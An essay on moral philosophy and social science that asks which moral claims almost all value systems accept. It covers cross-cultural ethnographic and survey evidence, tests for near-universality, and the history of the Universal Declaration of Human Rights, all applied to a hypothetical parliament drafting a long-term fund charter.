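The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers more than cooperation, since people everywhere also care about sexual conduct and the treatment of the dead. He suspects that every community would condemn someone who punched a stranger in the face without provocation. Curry and colleagues replied that harm has no fixed moral value, since people condemn unprovoked violence but approve of punishment and self-defence. They also suggested that much sexual morality solves problems of cooperation over sex, and that people condemn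 adultery, for example, because it breaks a bargain.

Bloom's objection matters to the parliament even if the reply is right. Its members would probably propose a rule against unprovoked violence among their first, but the seven behaviours do not include one because the coders never looked for it. The seven are therefore not a complete list of what people share. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck concluded in 1906, after a wide survey of history and ethnography, that people everywhere prohibit homicide and theft and approve of charity, mutual aid and honesty.

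Bloom also mentioned utilitarian friends who deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that their survey had looked for such views and found none, so these people must be outliers. That is true of whole societies, but an ethnographer who summarises what a village believes will seldom record the one villager who disagrees. Agreement among 60 societies therefore doesn't show how many people within each society agree, and the parliament's own citizens include utilitarians and anarchists.

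Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that shared moral rules often do harm. They wrote that India's ban on killing cows has led to overgrazing, so that both people and cattle starve, and that most countries' bans on selling a kidney rule out bargains that would help both sides. Curry and colleagues replied that Hindus may protect cows as members of the family or as symbols of the group, and that strategies for cooperation can be expected to misfire sometimes. But if a rule about cattle can count as a rule about kin, it is hard to imagine a moral rule that would refute their theory. The parliament does not need the theory, but Smith and Kurzban's examples are still a warning that a rule can be very popular and leave people worse off.

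### The same values in a different order

The fourth critic, the philosopher David Wong, raised the problem that matters most for a charter, which is that people who share a list of values can still disagree about which should give way when two conflict. He doubted that any framework could justify a single correct answer to every serious conflict.

Curry and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they resolved conflicts between values. Their coders found 18 passages describing a conflict between two of the seven values. Fourteen involved family, and nine of those set family against the group. The researchers had the impression that societies differed in whether family or group came first, and that the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to keeping the peace in others.

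Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 orders (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A society that used any of these orders would still approve of all seven, so the parliament cannot learn from the 961 favourable judgements which order its citizens use.

Questionnaires are more useful here because respondents can rate one value above another. In a study the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992, 40 groups of students and teachers from 20 countries, with about 200 people in each group, rated 56 values on a scale from minus 1 to 7. According to the summary by Curry and colleagues, Schwartz found that four broad types of value were "close to universals": conformity, tradition, benevolence, and what he called universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. But people in communal societies gave more importance to tradition, conformity and benevolence, while people in societies that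 rely more on contracts gave more to universalism, self-direction and stimulation.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) provides newer figures from a wider public. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most people psychologists study.) The study uses moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere draw on several distinct moral concerns and that cultures build different moralities from them. Its revised questionnaire has 36 statements covering six concerns: care for those who suffer, equality of shares, proportionality (reward according to effort or merit), loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. In May 2021, 3,902 people in 19 nations, about 205 in each, rated how well each statement described them, from 1 to 5. The researchers matched each national sample to the population by age, gender and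 political orientation.

| Nation | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 |

Care had the highest average in nine of the 19 nations, proportionality in four, authority in three (Colombia, Mexico and Peru) and loyalty in two (Egypt and the United Arab Emirates). Care and proportionality tied in Belgium. Purity did not rank first in any nation. The table omits it because people in different nations seem to have understood the purity statements differently, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing those scores.

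Some of these rankings are fragile. Loyalty leads care in Egypt by 0.04 points, a gap too small to mean anything in a sample of 205. The scores also depend partly on how people use a rating scale. The highest Japanese average is below the lowest Egyptian one, but Japanese people are unlikely to care less about their most important value than Egyptians do about their least important. The gaps between values within a nation are more informative. Irish respondents rated care 0.72 points above loyalty, while Egyptians rated the two about equally. That difference could easily affect whether a country's charter put helping foreigners in distress ahead of serving its own citizens.

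The six concerns seem to be more than a Western invention, though the evidence is mixed. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested an older, shorter questionnaire in 30 societies. It supported at least five distinct moral concerns but found that particular statements were tied to them differently in Western and non-Western samples. Atari and colleagues cite a less favourable earlier test in 27 countries, which concluded that researchers could not safely compare national scores on that version.

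The new questionnaire also splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Across the 19 nations, people who valued equality were only slightly more likely to value proportionality (average correlation 0.21), and in Belgium the two were unrelated. Two members of parliament could therefore both demand a "fair" division of the fund's payout while one wants equal shares and the other wants more for those who work harder. In their comment on the 60-society study, Smith and Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other before the two split a payment. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the one who had worked less thought an equal split fairer.

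Rankings differ within countries too. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives put most weight on care and especially equality, while conservatives consider all six concerns important and rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do. Proportionality appeals to both sides. A national average can therefore describe a ranking that few citizens hold.

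### When kin and fairness conflict

The instructions for coding the 60 societies list both giving preferential treatment to one's family, as an example of helping kin, and dividing the proceeds of joint work without favouritism, as an example of fairness. The theory predicts that people will call both good. A society can approve of both, but they conflict when someone has to divide proceeds between relatives and non-relatives, and the coding did not require anyone to resolve that conflict.

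Suppose the fund makes small loans, as Franklin's did, and a loan officer has money for one more. The applicants are the officer's nephew and a stranger with a better business plan. Let K be the weight that the officer's society gives to helping kin and F the weight it gives to impartial fairness. Let k stand for how much the loan would help the family, and f for how unfair refusing the stranger would be. If people simply weigh the two values against each other, the officer should choose the nephew when

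K × k > F × f

An officer might have to choose between a nephew, whose family claim has a strength of 2, and a stranger, whose fairness claim has a strength of 3. In a society that gives family a weight of 2 and fairness a weight of 1, the nephew wins by 4 to 3. In a society that gives both a weight of 1, the stranger wins by 3 to 2. People in the first society may call the second one's officer cold, and people in the second may call the first one's officer corrupt. An ethnographer would still report that people in both societies value family and fairness. That report shows that both weights are above zero, but the decision depends on the ratio between them.

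People may also avoid weighing loyalty to kin against fairness by applying each in a different setting. A society can expect a man to favour his nephew at home and forbid him to do so in public office. The coding could not capture such a rule either, because it recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour. None of the 18 recorded conflicts was between loyalty to kin and fairness.

While developing their questionnaire, Atari and colleagues asked 971 people in the United States, India and Iran to rate two statements, one saying that people should stay loyal to their families and the other that they should do so even when family members are doing something wrong. Americans gave the first an average of 3.21 and the second 2.32, Indians 4.11 and 3.37, and Iranians 3.86 and 3.22. Wrongdoing weakened support for family loyalty in all three countries, but the Indian and Iranian averages stayed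 above the scale's midpoint, while the American average fell well below it. The comparison is rough because only 100 of the respondents were Iranian and "loyal" could mean visiting a brother in prison or lying to keep him out of it.

Even a single tradition can contain both answers to whether family loyalty comes before other duties. Wong pointed out that Confucius said a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. In the Greek play Antigone, the heroine buries her brother although the king has forbidden it. Audiences have found it hard to decide who is right for over two thousand years, presumably because they take both family duty and obedience to the king seriously.

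People can still agree on rankings in some areas. Curry and colleagues cite a 1976 study that asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia how serious various offences were. Respondents generally agreed on which offences were worse and how severely the state should punish them. Serious crimes may be an easy case, since few people feel any conflicting duty. The parliament can expect less agreement about whether officials may help their nephews than about whether embezzling from the fund is worse than littering.

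### Values since 1981

A charter meant to last 200 years also depends on whether people's rankings of values stay stable. Interviewers for the World Values Survey asked 40 questions about values, broadly defined, in all seven completed rounds. Between 1981 and 2022, about 406,000 people answered them in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. Countries' average answers grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

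Countries diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries in how justifiable people consider homosexuality rose by 141 percent. The spread rose by 61 percent for euthanasia and by 42 percent for the importance of teaching children obedience. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent in the country's first survey to 18 percent in its latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 percent to 49 percent.

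Values in different societies can also diverge while moving in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality in Canada rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020. In Hong Kong, where incomes had grown similarly, it rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The gap between them grew by half.

Rich Western countries have moved furthest from the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries have become more alike. On these questions, the world has not gradually adopted Western values, though some social scientists once expected trade, wealth and mass media to bring that about. The divergence was fastest in the earlier survey rounds and has since slowed. The eighth round, which began in January 2024 and is due to finish in 2026, should show whether it has stopped.

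These results conflict with the ethnographies less than they seem to, because the two mostly cover different topics. Few of the questions that divide countries most are about theft, courage or returning favours. Curry and colleagues cite an analysis by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban that used the same survey's data from about 90 countries and separated questions about cooperation from questions about sex and reproduction. The country people came from explained only 9 percent of the variation in their views on cooperation, such as whether lying is justifiable, and 22 percent of the variation in their views on sex and reproduction. Most of the disagreement on both topics was therefore between people in the same country.

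The survey's respondents became more divided in some countries and less divided in others, but American voters have sorted themselves into more distinct camps since 1988, mostly between 2008 and 2020. The Australian figures may be the most useful to the parliament. A rule against theft would have been a safer choice for an Australian committee writing a charter in 1981 than a statement on the importance of obedience, which would have fallen out of step with the country's values within a single lifetime.

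### Whom people think they owe

Two societies can share a value and still go to war over it. The coding instructions for the 60 societies list defending one's group in war and siding with it in a dispute as ways of helping the group. They describe respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A tribe whose members never rob each other but raid their neighbours would therefore count as respecting property.

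Reciprocity raises a similar problem, because it includes revenge. Among the earlier studies that Curry and colleagues review, one found that people prescribed revenge in 48 of 80 societies. Another found that a family could legitimately avenge a wrong in 90 of 168 societies, and had a duty to do so in 38. A charter based on the shared approval of reciprocity would have to exclude much of what people have meant by it.

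Loyalty also seems to weaken as the group gets larger. In earlier codings of traditional societies, loyalty to the local community was moderate or stronger in 77 of 83 societies (93 percent). Loyalty to the wider society reached that level in 60 of 84 (71 percent). Loyalty to the ethnic group was middling or high in 45 of 86 (52 percent), though a different researcher coded this last measure on a different scale.

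The large comparisons contain almost no evidence on how much people care about those who are not yet born, which is what the parliament would most like to know. None of the seven cooperative behaviours is a duty to later generations. The closest item in the coding instructions is passing on property to one's offspring, which is listed as a way of helping family. The 36 statements in Atari and colleagues' questionnaire cover parents, elders and tradition, but none mentions descendants. Surveys of experts on discounting do cover the distant future, but the respondents are economists and philosophers.

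The cooperation theory gives some reason to expect weak concern for people in the far future. Curry and colleagues suggest that obligations to kin, group and superiors appear so often in their records partly because people cooperated with these partners more often than with anonymous strangers. They call this a conjecture that needs testing. If it is right, the parliament's voters may feel little obligation to people born in 2150, who cannot return a favour. Concern for them would have to come through the family line or loyalty to a nation that outlives its members.

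The statements about care in the 19-nation survey do not limit it to any group (one is that "we should all care for people who are in emotional pain"), and the average care score was above the midpoint of the scale in every nation, though only just in Japan. Schwartz's universalism is similarly broad. People who hold such values could apply them to later generations without changing their principles, but these answers do not show whether they do, or how much they would give up to do so.

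Better evidence may soon be available for Europe. According to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, its new questionnaire adds a "sustainable future" to older subjects such as family, work and religion. Interviews began in the first country in December 2025, with the others following during 2026. The answers will be most useful to the parliament if people had to weigh the interests of later generations against something they want now, since almost anyone will say that the future matters when they don't have to give up anything for it.

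## Testing whether a claim is near-universal

The surveys give the parliament a list of things people approve of, but people can approve of a rule for very different reasons. One citizen's religion may require it, another may see no good objection to it, and a third may accept it because it suits her or because everyone she knows accepts it. Agreement that depends on convenience or on what other people think is a poor basis for a charter meant to last 200 years.

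So the parliament needs a test of what it means for almost every value system to accept a claim. There are at least five candidates:

- **Assertion:** most people in almost every group say the claim is true.
- **Own reasons:** almost every value system can support the claim from its own principles.
- **Rejection:** nobody could reasonably reject the claim as a basis for living with others.
- **Usefulness:** the thing the claim recommends helps people to pursue almost any aim.
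- **Abundance:** people would still agree if they became much richer and knew much more.

A claim can pass one of these and fail another.

### What people say

Survey researchers can apply the assertion test directly, but they have to decide what to count. Suppose 96 percent of citizens support a rule that every child must attend school, and the other 4 percent all belong to one religious community that teaches its children at home. The rule easily passes the test if researchers count people, but if they count value systems, one of perhaps ten rejects it. The ethnographers' counts have the opposite fault, because they treat each society as a single entry regardless of any dissent within it.

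People also have reasons to say what those around them say. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people's moral views will converge in the long run, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that anyone who voices very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate. Their example is the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy as a religious practice until the US government pressured it heavily. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice.

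Their disapproval is presumably sincere, so officials would be wrong to discount it. But the example shows that pressure can produce agreement that later looks like conviction, and the parliament cannot learn how the agreement came about from a survey taken at one date.

### Different reasons for the same rule

The American philosopher John Rawls built his later political theory on a version of the own-reasons test. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could support the same constitution through an overlapping consensus, the kind of agreement the Norwegian committee looked for. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide, gives the example of Catholics who accept Rawls's principles of justice because of the natural law tradition and secular humanists who accept them for other reasons.

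Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants in parts of Europe tolerated each other mainly because neither side could win, and either might have stopped once it was strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus think the shared principle is right, so they have a reason to keep to it when the balance of power changes, as it probably will several times in 200 years. The parliament could find out which kind of agreement it has by asking each party what it would do with a two-thirds majority.

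Rawls sought agreement only among reasonable views, roughly those whose holders are willing to offer others fair terms and tolerate disagreement. A party that wants to impose its faith by law therefore doesn't count against the consensus. Leaving it out may be right, but doing so makes agreement look wider than it is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more interested in agreement on particular decisions. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) describes incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle on a rule or a result without settling the theory behind it. Many people want to protect endangered species, for example. Some believe that humans have duties to nature, others that rare species keep ecosystems stable, and others that an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. They can pass a law together without deciding who is right.

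Sunstein thought that judges depend on such agreements. They have many cases, little time, and colleagues they must keep working with. It helps if they can agree that 60 miles an hour is a sensible speed limit and that Jones broke it, without sharing a theory of punishment. Giving narrow reasons also shows respect, because judges can decide a speeding case without attacking a colleague's deepest beliefs. Sunstein noted that Rawls had mostly considered the reverse, where people who disagree about particulars can agree on something abstract.

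On this approach, the charter would bar managers from buying shares in companies that use forced labour, without giving any account of human freedom. This causes problems later, because a narrow rule gives little help with cases its drafters did not foresee, and successors who look for its purpose will find several. The reasons for a rule can also stop applying at different times. If chemists learn to make every useful drug without wild plants, people who protected rare species for the sake of medicine will have no reason left to do so, while those who believe in duties to nature will continue.

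### What nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This test does not depend on what people currently say.

Applying the test means working out who would have the strongest complaint if everyone followed a proposed principle, then doing the same for the alternatives. The complaints must be ones that anybody in that position would have, such as injury, poverty or loss of control over their own life. Each person may complain only on their own behalf.

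Suppose the fund owns a mine that could add $5 a year to each of ten million pensions by using forced labour. The pensioners would gain $50 million a year in total, but Scanlon's test compares individual complaints instead of adding up benefits. If the parliament forbids forced labour, each pensioner loses at most $5 a year, whereas allowing it would take away a labourer's freedom and perhaps his health. The labourer can reasonably reject a principle that permits forced labour, and no pensioner has a comparable complaint against a ban.

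A claim can pass this test even if most people deny it. A slave in 1800 could reasonably have rejected any principle that allowed slavery, however popular. The test checks whether people ought to agree with a claim, so a parliament that wants to know whether they do agree will still need the other tests.

The difficult word is "reasonably". In *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Darwall asks what makes something a ground for reasonable rejection. He considers a utilitarian who finds it self-evident what rational people should aim at. She might reject every principle that leaves the world less happy than it could be. If her objection is reasonable, very few principles will pass, but calling it unreasonable rules out utilitarianism before the test begins.

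Scanlon also excludes complaints that an outcome is bad in itself rather than bad for somebody. This makes it hard to say what the test implies for animals and future people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as separate problems. Cows cannot take part in an agreement, and people who exist only because a charter was adopted have at best an odd complaint against it.

### Useful whatever people want

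Rawls had used a different idea in his earlier book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it or what they would want from life. He argued that they would still want certain things that help with almost any plan. He called these primary goods, and his list included rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He also counted health as a primary good, though one that society controls less directly.

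Nobody knows what later citizens will want, so the usefulness test suits long-run policy, as do Solow's productive capacity and Schmidt's freedom. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) use a related idea to look for policy aims, such as avoiding waste and catastrophe, that would serve many widely shared preferences.

But primary goods do not help everyone equally. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that they suit people with individual plans better than people who believe a good life needs a particular kind of society. Higher incomes are of little use to monks who have taken a vow of poverty. More freedom and opportunity may even destroy a religious village, because the young can use them to leave.

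People can also want the same thing without agreeing morally. In Kant's example, King Francis I of France supposedly said that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan, and they went to war over it. Even if everyone in the imagined country wants wealth, that does not show that anyone wants other people to have it, let alone people born in 2150.

### When there is enough for everyone

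Moorhouse and MacAskill think that much present agreement will not last if people become very wealthy. They accept that people with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy. They think this is because these goods are useful for many purposes, so people can agree on them without agreeing on the purposes.

Hedonists think that pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well, while preference-satisfaction theorists think that getting what one wants does. Neither group treats physical health as good in itself, but sick people usually enjoy life less and get less of what they want, so both groups will pay for hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and technology can reshape people's lives, the two groups will want to spend money differently. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be a uniform state of bliss with hardly any wishes left, which someone who values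 satisfying wishes might consider worse than an ordinary life.

The fund can illustrate the mechanism. Let N be the yearly cost of the health care and schooling that all parties want, and P the fund's yearly payout. As long as P is no more than N, the parties can agree on how to spend all of it. After that,

share of the payout that everyone agrees on = N / P

Under the charter that reinvests two percentage points of its return, the payout starts at $1 billion and grows by 2 percent a year. If N stays at $10 billion, the parties can agree on the whole payout for about 116 years. By year 200 the payout is about $52 billion, and they agree on only 19 percent of it, even though none of them has changed their views.

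In practice N would probably rise, because doctors keep finding new things to treat, and agreement would then last longer. The parties might also settle for less than the full amount each could use. Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind a much richer world than a $100 billion fund could produce, one in which advanced AI has made those who decide how society develops millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Their argument is still a good reason not to treat agreement about means as evidence of agreement about ends.

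They expect further thought to divide people too. Two people who start from the same spot and walk in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree today partly because they have done so little moral reflection.

Knowledge can also lead people to agree. The same essay gives the example of two people who disagree over legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society, a disagreement that better evidence could settle. The abundance test therefore has to allow for claims gaining support as people learn more, as well as losing it.

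### Three claims

The table applies the five tests to three claims that often appear on lists of shared values. The entries are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with some of them.

| Test | Pointless suffering is bad | Slavery, torture and genocide are forbidden | People need general-purpose means such as health and liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Passes | Passes today; the ban on slavery would have failed in 1700 | Passes for health, less clearly for liberty |
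| Own reasons | Passes | Passes, though some views allow rare exceptions | Passes |
| Rejection | Passes for people, unclear for animals | Passes clearly | Passes for a basic minimum, not for any particular amount |
| Usefulness | Passes only in part, since avoiding pain is mainly an end in itself | Passes for potential victims, not for those who would profit | Passes almost by definition |
| Abundance | Probably passes | Probably passes, with doubts about new cases | Doubtful |

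The claim about suffering gets much of its support from the word "pointless". A monk who fasts, a judge who sends people to prison and a farmer who keeps hens in cages can all accept it, because none of them thinks the suffering involved is pointless. Wealth could make the claim more demanding, because if people can get the same food without hurting animals, the animals' suffering no longer serves a purpose.

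The ban on slavery, torture and genocide does best on the rejection test, since hardly anyone could have a stronger complaint than the victims. It is less secure on the own-reasons test than it looks. A strict utilitarian can support a ban on torture as the rule with the best results, but unlike someone who believes that torture violates human dignity, she would have to give it up in a case where torture prevented something worse. The two agree on nearly every real case, which is probably enough for a charter.

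As knowledge grows, people could also face cases where it is unclear whether the word "slavery" applies. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people may one day design digital minds that willingly serve others and enjoy it. Those who oppose slavery because of the misery it causes might accept this, while those who object to one being owning another would not.

Health and liberty do best on the usefulness test and worst on the abundance test because both are means to other ends. People with different aims can therefore agree on them, but that agreement matters most when means are scarce. The parliament could safely spend its early payouts on clean water and clinics, but it has much less reason to assume that a permanent rule to maximise health spending will still please everyone in 2200.

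### Thin words and thick meanings

The wording of a claim also affects how many people accept it. Rector's *Will We March with the World's Children?* quotes the political theorist Michael Walzer, who argued in *Thick and Thin* (1994) that moral terms have "minimal and maximal meanings". A society's thick morality is its full set of moral ideas, bound up with its history, religion and institutions. Thin morality is the small part that people in different societies share.

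Walzer began his book with a television picture of marchers in Prague in 1989, carrying signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant, and could have marched with them. They wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and to privileges for party officials. If the same people had later debated how to pay for the country's health service, they would have meant different things by "justice", and Walzer would have had less reason to think his own view should count.

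Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* lists objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor among Walzer's thin agreements. No society lives by thin morality alone. Walzer described it as "some reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities", so observers find it by comparing societies. But this overlap shows only what people believe, and slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it.

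A thin agreement is real, but vague words can make it look larger than it is. Sunstein observes that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, and favour racial equality but are divided over affirmative action. Legislators similarly require a regulation to be "feasible" or to leave "a margin of safety", and let officials who were not party to the agreement decide what this means. Sunstein also says that some constitutions in Eastern Europe became possible because the drafters agreed on abstract clauses and left the arguments for later.

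People agree that murder is wrong partly because the word means wrongful killing. Anyone who thinks a particular killing was justified will say it was not murder. "Cruelty" and "exploitation" work in a similar way, so a survey that finds 99 percent of people against cruelty may show little more than that they know what the word means.

The parliament can guard against this by attaching cases to each sentence before it votes. For example, if the charter forbids investment in companies that profit from torture, the members should decide whether that includes a firm that makes canes for schools, or one that runs prisons with long solitary confinement. They may agree that electric shocks count as torture but disagree about caning and solitary confinement. If so, they should say that their agreement covers only electric shocks.

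### How governments agreed on the Universal Declaration

The best-known attempt to write down moral claims for the whole world is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN set up a Commission on Human Rights in 1946, with 18 member states and Eleanor Roosevelt as chair. Its members at first disagreed about whether to write a declaration or a binding treaty, but they completed the declaration first. John Humphrey, a Canadian UN official, prepared the outline, and the French lawyer René Cassin wrote the first draft. The philosophical differences were plain from the start. According to a recollection in a United Nations history, Peng Chung Chang, the Chinese vice-chairman, suggested that the UN's staff spend a few months studying Confucianism.

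The draft then went to a committee of the General Assembly. According to Cançado Trindade's *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, the committee spent 81 meetings on the draft and received 168 formal proposals to amend it. The committee approved the text by 29 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. On 10 December 1948 the full Assembly adopted it by 48 votes to none.

The UN General Assembly's *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) lists eight abstentions: the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Honduras and Yemen did not vote. The other 48 of the 58 members, or 83 percent, supported the text, and none opposed it.

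That is an impressive result on the assertion test, but only for governments. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Most of today's 193 UN members therefore had no part in the decision. Later support is better evidence. Cançado Trindade writes that the Declaration helped to inspire more than seventy human rights treaties, and many newer states have copied its ideas into their constitutions.

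The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives few reasons for the rights it lists. According to NYU GIAS's *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, the report of a commission at New York University, its main principle is human dignity, which neither the Declaration nor the later treaties define. Some governments think that corporal punishment is compatible with the Declaration's ban on torture, and others emphatically disagree. They also disagree about whether denying convicted prisoners the vote violates the article on democracy. The commission regards this openness as one of the Declaration's great virtues because countries can apply the same text in their own ways, but it also allows a state to endorse the ban on torture while continuing to use corporal punishment.

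### Agreeing without saying why

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known explanation of how such an agreement is possible. The Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason* reprints his address to the second conference of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. He told the delegates that people's minds had never been so deeply divided and that they no longer had any common foundation for theory. He said they could still agree on "common practical notions", because people can reach the same conclusion about how to act through different arguments.

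Maritain thought the arguments for human rights mattered. He was convinced that his own justification was the only one solidly based on truth, and he expected a rationalist to believe the same of a quite different one. They could still work together, as long as neither demanded that the other accept his justification first.

People usually remember the idea as a joke. Lewis, who writes about Maritain's place in Catholic thought, says Maritain replied that people can agree on which rights to protect, "provided no one asks us why". Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* quotes Maritain's own version from *Man and the State* (1951), in which someone at a meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. In that version, the champions themselves answer that they agree as long as nobody asks them why.

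This is the purest form of the own-reasons test. Its weakness over 200 years is that people use their reasons to decide new cases. A Catholic who bases the right to life on the soul and a secular lawyer who bases it on a person's interests will agree that shooting prisoners is wrong, but their reasons lead to different conclusions about abortion. As new cases arise, the parties will have to ask for each other's reasons after all.

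### The UNESCO inquiry

UNESCO also tried to show that the world's philosophies already shared principles. In March and April 1947 it sent 150 to 170 questionnaires to thinkers, politicians, religious figures and institutions. About 60 replied, according to an article by anthropologist Mark Goodale in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). A committee chaired by historian E. H. Carr met in Paris in June to assess the answers and sent its conclusions to the Commission on Human Rights in August.

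Half a century later, some historians and political theorists took the inquiry as proof that human rights are universal. In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale recalls arguing in 2005 that anthropological evidence did not support universality. A political theorist replied that the "UNESCO Philosophers' Committee" had already found the principles of human rights in all the world's cultures. Goodale traced the claim to a 2001 book by Mary Ann Glendon, and from there to a 1949 UNESCO volume with an introduction by Maritain. He then searched archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston.

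The 1949 volume contained 30 replies and an essay on Soviet rights whose author had received a fee. Goodale found 22 replies that the volume had left out, along with letters from people explaining why they had refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. Among those who did reply, the British critic Herbert Read wrote that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist "on the universal scale". Many on the left regarded human rights as an obsolete eighteenth-century idea.

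The inquiry also had little influence on the Declaration. The Commission on Human Rights considered the report in a closed session in December 1947 and voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute it to member states. Most members apparently had not known that UNESCO was conducting a survey. The New York University report nevertheless says that Maritain assembled a philosophers' committee in 1946 as part of the preliminary work, and that the committee's work then moved to the Commission. Goodale dates the start of the inquiry to 1947, under UNESCO's director, Julian Huxley, and the philosopher Jacques Havet, and does not list Maritain among the committee's members. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) likewise describes Maritain's formal part in the drafting as brief.

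Goodale argues convincingly that UNESCO's inquiry does not prove near-universal agreement. UNESCO chose whom to ask, gave them a list of rights to consider, and heard back from no more than about 40 percent. Even if all 60 respondents had agreed, this would have shown only what a group of prominent people thought in 1947. For the same reason, their disagreements do not show that ordinary people in different cultures reject the rights on the list. The evidence from governments, ethnographies and surveys therefore has to be strong enough without the inquiry.

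### The relativist's objection

A moral relativist holds that moral claims are right or wrong only by the standards of some culture. On this view, a supposedly universal claim is one culture's standard applied to everyone else, often by a culture with the power to impose it. Western governments and writers did have far more influence on the wording of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights than the peoples those governments ruled.

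In 1947 the American Anthropological Association published a *Statement on Human Rights*, a classic relativist text that challenged universal claims on grounds of cultural diversity. Goodale discovered that its author, Melville Herskovits, had adapted it from his answer to a UNESCO inquiry. Later writers used the same inquiry to refute relativism.

The argument resumed in the 1990s as a dispute over "Asian values". The Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan wrote that the extent of rights is a "product of the historical experiences of particular peoples". Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, accepted that traditions interpret rights differently, but thought Kausikan was offering a sophisticated excuse for authoritarian government.

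Part of the relativist's case is compatible with the parliament's project. A relativist can agree that almost all value systems accept a claim, because that is a statement about what people believe. Kausikan may also be right that ideas about rights come from particular histories, but an idea's origin does not determine who has reason to accept it. A prisoner in Singapore has the same reason to object to torture as a prisoner in France, whichever country banned it first.

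Relativism is also an awkward basis for tolerance. Herskovits wanted respect for all cultures, but a duty on everyone to respect every culture is itself a universal moral claim. If a culture believes in conquering its neighbours, a consistent relativist can call this wrong only by the standards of some other culture. Members of a culture also rarely all agree on what it permits. For example, an ambassador and an imprisoned journalist may disagree about this even though both are loyal to the same tradition.

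The New York University commission adds that someone can call a moral claim true without calling it certain. Those who defend a right should give reasons, listen to objections and admit they may be wrong. This answers the charge of disrespect better than the charge of power, since people in weak countries have often had little chance to make their objections heard.

One compromise is to claim less, as Donnelly (2007) did in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights*. The reply *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008) summarises his view as treating the concepts of human rights as largely universal, with more room for differences in how people understand them and still more in how they put them into practice. This fits the evidence better than a claim that everyone agrees on the details. But vague words are again a problem, because a government can accept the concept of a fair trial and then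 apply its own idea of fairness. For the fund, the parliament can reduce that risk by listing a few cases in each ban, though some parties that would have accepted the general wording may then refuse to sign.

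## Policy conclusions that hold under many value systems

People who accept the same moral claims can still want different policies, so the parliament cannot write its charter from a list of near-universal claims alone. It also has to compare options. Some comparisons give the same result whichever value system a member starts from, and the parliament can adopt these robust conclusions without deciding which value system is right.

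### Options that every view prefers

Suppose the members are considering three uses for a first-year payout of $1 billion, and the country has three value systems:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians | Clean water | Motorway | Cathedral |
| Greens | Clean water | Cathedral | Motorway |
| Traditionalists | Cathedral | Clean water | Motorway |

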